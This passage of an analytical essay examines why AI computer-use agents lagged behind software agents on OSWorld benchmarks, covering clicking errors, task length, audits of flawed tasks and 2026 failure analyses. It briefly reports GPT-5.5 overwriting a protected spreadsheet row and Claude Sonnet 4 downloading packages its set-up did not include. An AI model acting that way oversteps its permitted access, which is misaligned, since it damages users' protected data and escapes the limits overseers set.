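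The human times are rough too. Each OSWorld 2.0 time combines the judgments of two annotators, who gave ranges such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". METR found that 80% of its own estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. Errors of that size partly cancel over 108 tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low would not.

Computer use and software work are not fully separate. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or programming interfaces on 77 of the 108 tasks and mainly through the graphical interface on only five. Its score therefore measures how well it gets office work done on a computer more than how well it operates a screen.

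A horizon of around 20 minutes also falls where neither benchmark has many tasks. Most OSWorld tasks take a person under three minutes, and only 25 OSWorld 2.0 tasks take less than 45 minutes. Measured human times and results for individual tasks of 3 to 45 minutes would help estimate the ratio between computer-use and software horizons more than higher scores on either benchmark would.

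## Failure analyses and task audits: why computer use lagged

METR's comparison measured how far computer use lagged behind software in early 2025, but it did not establish why. Agents may have been bad at seeing the screen and clicking in the right place, or bad at staying on course over a series of actions. OSWorld might also have been a poor test of computer use. The evidence suggests that inaccurate clicking held early agents back a great deal but did not account for the whole gap, and that agents in 2026 fail mostly for other reasons.

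### Clicking and vision

Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed attempts by agents built on GPT-4V and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often described a correct plan in their code comments but then clicked in the wrong place. In one attempt, an agent looking for women's jerseys in an online shop clicked the button for saving a favourite instead of a product category's picture, and couldn't find its way back.

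This figure shows how often failed attempts included a bad click. It doesn't show how many would have succeeded without one, and the causes of failure are hard to separate. An agent that had to reduce a photo's brightness in GIMP kept opening the wrong windows until it ran out of steps. Xie and colleagues attributed this to poor knowledge of the software, but the agent's code names the correct menu and item. The agent had guessed that menu items were 28 pixels apart, and it clicked the wrong ones.

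One way to test the clicking explanation is to give agents an accessibility tree, which lists the position of every button as text. This raised GPT-4o's score from 5.03% to 11.36%, but the model still failed nearly nine tasks in ten. The test is imperfect because the trees are long, leave out much of what the screenshot shows and work poorly with some programs.

A better test keeps the same model for planning and adds a second one for clicking. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) describes such an experiment with Jedi, the small model that later helped o3. GPT-4o looked at the screen and described the next action in words, and Jedi turned the description into a click or keystroke. With the same 15-step limit, the pair scored 22.7%, more than four times GPT-4o's score from screenshots alone in the original study.

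Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, that raises GPT-4o's computer-use horizon from about 5 seconds to 38 seconds. Help from Jedi lengthened o3's horizon about fourfold. These gains equal two to three doublings, while a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. Some of the leading OSWorld entries already had such help in spring 2025, so it did not close all of METR's gap.

Computer-use agents need to plan in addition to clicking accurately. The specialist models were good at locating things on the screen but much weaker at planning. UI-TARS-1.5, the specialist model that led OSWorld in spring 2025, completed 12.3% of the tasks in *WorldGUI* (2025), a benchmark that starts desktop tasks from many different states. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, completed 36.0%.

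In July 2025, METR offered the click errors as one hypothesis for the gap, but noted a similar gap on WebArena, where agents don't have to aim a mouse. This is good evidence that clicking wasn't the only problem, though the two benchmarks may not share a cause. A horizon close to a benchmark's typical human time means only that agents pass about half the tasks. They could fail the other half for different reasons on websites and in desktop programs.

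Changes to the windows on screen also easily confused early agents. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent using screenshots with numbered elements succeeded 51% of the time. When they moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with other programs, success fell to between 15% and 37%. The agents could sometimes switch windows, but they failed to enlarge one that was too small.

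A shortage of training data may explain many of these weaknesses. Xie and colleagues point out that the internet has plenty of code but few detailed records of people operating software. In July 2025, XLANG Lab attributed the success of the leading computer-use models mainly to extensive recordings of people doing tasks.

### Acting coherently

Thomas Kwa initially suggested another cause when he posted preliminary results before METR's full comparison. He guessed that models were good at taking in a long context but bad at acting coherently. He thought this might also explain why AI couldn't do the average real-world task that takes a person an hour. A reader replied that poor vision and mouse control more likely explained the OSWorld scores, and expected AI to do well on self-contained one-hour tasks that needed neither. Kwa's January 2026 note for METR mentions poor perception, which is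 closer to the reader's view.

OSWorld's tasks are so short that they hardly test whether an agent can stay coherent. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) lists the fewest actions a person would need for each of the 369 tasks, where an action is a single operation such as a click, a piece of typing or a keyboard shortcut. Two graduate students took the steps from the tutorial or forum post behind each task when they could, and otherwise worked them out themselves. They checked each other's lists and carried out the actions in OSWorld's virtual machine. The average task length by program ranges from 4.6 actions in GIMP to 13.6 in LibreOffice Calc.

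Epoch AI puts the median task length at six actions. One task of that length is filling the background of an open image with green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, at 104 actions, is marking multiple-choice exam papers and entering the results in a spreadsheet.

A model that can complete an hour of software work is unlikely to lose track of its goal within six actions. Small errors still add up quickly, though. If each action has the same independent chance e of ruining the task, the chance of completing n actions is

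s = (1 − e)ⁿ

For a task of six actions, a 40% success rate means an error rate of about 14% per action, the students' 72% means about 5%, and 86% means about 2.5%. On this simple model, agents had to cut their error rate per action by a factor of nearly six to improve their OSWorld scores as much as they did between spring 2025 and August 2026.

Retries break the independence assumption. An agent that notices a bad click can often try again, so its real rate of bad clicks may be well above 14%. Errors also cluster. Xie and colleagues found that a misclick could open an unrelated program, after which the agent repeated the click or carried on in the wrong place. Other failures, such as misreading the instruction, aren't tied to any single action.

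Abhyankar and colleagues found that the leading agents also took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. If a 40% success rate is spread over that many steps, the error rate works out to between 5.5% and 10% per step. The extra steps also take a lot of time, which time horizons don't reflect. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, a job that should take a typical user under 30 seconds.

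Kwa's guess was partly an answer to the wider question of why people still did so many short tasks themselves. Epoch AI took up this question in its spring 2025 comparison of OSWorld with software, and its main answer was that horizons differ between kinds of work. OSWorld shows how short they can be outside software, but they can also be long. A similar analysis of chess programs would have given horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s.

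The essay also argues that real work often needs a success rate of 95% or more. Extending METR's curve to 99% reduces a one-hour horizon to less than a minute, although METR's data are too thin to measure reliability that high. Finally, many short tasks depend on context that the AI doesn't have. A model can write a good email in seconds, but it may not know the sender's schedule or what two people agreed in an earlier conversation. These explanations don't require agents to be incoherent, and missing context would be a problem even for an agent that operated a computer perfectly.

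### Flaws in OSWorld's tasks

Epoch AI also audited 361 OSWorld tasks after the July 2025 corrections, leaving out eight that need Google Drive. One author judged whether each task could be completed with only a terminal, whether scripts could replace much of the clicking and whether the task had serious errors. The other author gave a second opinion on a random sample, and the published shares reflect how often the two agreed. The table gives the main findings and the likely effect of each on the computer-use horizon.

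| Feature of the tasks | Share of tasks | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A terminal is enough | About 15% | Horizon too long |
| Scripts can replace much of the clicking | About 30% more | Horizon too long |
| Serious errors | About 10% | Horizon usually too short |
| Ambiguous instructions | At most 28% | Horizon too short |
| Live data from the internet | About 10% | Later horizons too short if websites change |
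| Changed instructions | Most in July 2025, about 10% since | Growth too fast if the changes removed obstacles |

Almost half of the tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface. In one, the agent must use the command line to force a frozen program to quit. In another, it must fill each blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value above, which a short script can do. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software packages for editing spreadsheets even though its set-up didn't include a tool for running code.

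Tasks that can be done through a terminal or script make agents look better at using a screen than they are. In the original study, GPT-4o completed 41.67% of the operating-system tasks but only 6.16% of the office tasks when it had both screenshots and the accessibility tree. Suppose an agent scores 40% overall, passing 80% of the terminal tasks and 60% of those that can be done with scripts. It would then pass only 18% of the remaining tasks, which need the interface. If all the tasks were equally long, its horizon on those remaining tasks would be 27 seconds, compared with 97 seconds across all tasks.

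Serious task errors usually lower scores by making correct work fail. One task asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but its checking script also requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which is not in the instruction. A few scripts are too lenient. For a task that asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable size.

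Errors in the tasks had little effect on METR's horizon estimate. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent that scored 40% would have passed 44% of the valid tasks, and its horizon would rise from 97 seconds to 120. But the students would also have failed the impossible tasks, which would have inflated METR's correction to the human times. Correcting for both effects gives a horizon of 108 seconds.

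Ambiguous instructions lower scores for reasons that have little to do with operating a computer. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on several slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Epoch AI's two authors disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough. The 28% ceiling in the table comes from the students' failure rate and is only a loose guide, because a student could correctly guess what an ambiguous instruction meant. As with broken tasks, the students' failures partly offset the effect on the horizon.

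Changes to the benchmark mainly distort the trend. XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems for OSWorld-Verified, including changed websites, unclear instructions and unreliable scoring. Such corrections can raise scores even if the models haven't improved. Scores can also fall when live websites change. For example, the script for one hotel search task relies on an exact TripAdvisor page layout. The July 2025 corrections affect the growth measured since then, not METR's original gap.

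None of these flaws is large enough to explain a 40- to 100-fold gap. The largest plausible correction, which accounts for tasks that need little clicking, would widen the gap.

### What goes wrong in 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* describes a different set of problems. XLANG Lab examined attempts by all the models it tested on its long office workflows and concluded that they mostly failed because they lost requirements from the instruction, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user or submitted work without checking it. Trouble with basic clicking or coding was less often the cause.

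In one task, the agent processes purchase orders while messages arrive in a team chat. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the approved suppliers. Agents tended to carry on with their original plan. In another task, agents submitted an incomplete visa application instead of asking for the missing financial evidence. In a third, agents had to make a 3D model of a support bracket from an engineering drawing, and they produced brackets that looked reasonable but had the wrong geometry.

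Agents also did little to correct mistakes. XLANG Lab divided the attempts into short stretches and classified what the agent was doing in each. Recovering from errors and repairing earlier work together took less than 7% of the effort for every model. Locating things on the screen was the most common activity, at 15.5%, and checking results took 9.8%. The small share for repair matters because even the best model completed only about a fifth of the tasks.

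Two other analyses also found few failures that were purely about clicking. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) classified 80 failures by GPT-5.4 when it could use only the screen. The main problem was carrying out the workflow in 61.3% of them, and navigating the interface or locating the right control in the other 38.7%. *ElderBench* (2026) tests phone agents on requests from older adults. Of 63 failures by the agent AutoGLM, only two were mainly errors of vision or action. Misunderstanding the request or the agent's limits accounted for 36, and poor planning or losing track of the task for 21.

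Together with the 2024 click analysis, these results suggest that the main obstacle has changed from clicking accurately to keeping track of the task. Higher scores on short tasks are consistent with this, because an agent that often missed its target couldn't pass 86% of them. Kwa's early guess about coherence therefore seems to describe the agents of 2026 better than those of early 2025.

But the comparison has serious weaknesses. The 2024 analysis counted every failure that included a bad click, while *GUI vs. CLI* and *ElderBench* assigned each failure one main cause. XLANG Lab chose tasks with hidden information and changing requirements, which made failures of that kind likely. The agents of 2024 may have handled these just as badly but rarely got far enough for it to matter.

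GPT-5.5 tended to use code and files on *OSWorld 2.0*, which also gave it fewer chances to misclick. But in the purchase-order task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row.

Vision and timing still cause trouble on some tasks. In a travel-booking task, agents saw the close button on a moving advertisement, but it had moved by the time they clicked. Among tasks that XLANG Lab expected to take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. The team attributes this to demands such as quick reactions and checking edited video, and concludes that findings about software horizons carry over only partly to computer use. The percentages imply a group of just 9 or 18 tasks, so they are weak evidence.

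Much of the drop in scores could also come from the same kinds of error accumulating over longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83.5% of the short OSWorld-Verified tasks. If it took about 30 steps on each, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, its chance of a fatal error was about 0.6% per step. At that rate, it would complete 32% of tasks that take 190 steps, its average on *OSWorld 2.0* when it took one action at a time. It completed 18.5%, so length could account for most of the drop. But if one short task in ten was impossible to pass, the implied error rate per step is lower, the predicted score rises to 62%, and the special difficulties of the long tasks matter much more. A more direct test would be to classify the failures of old and new models on the same tasks, using the same categories.
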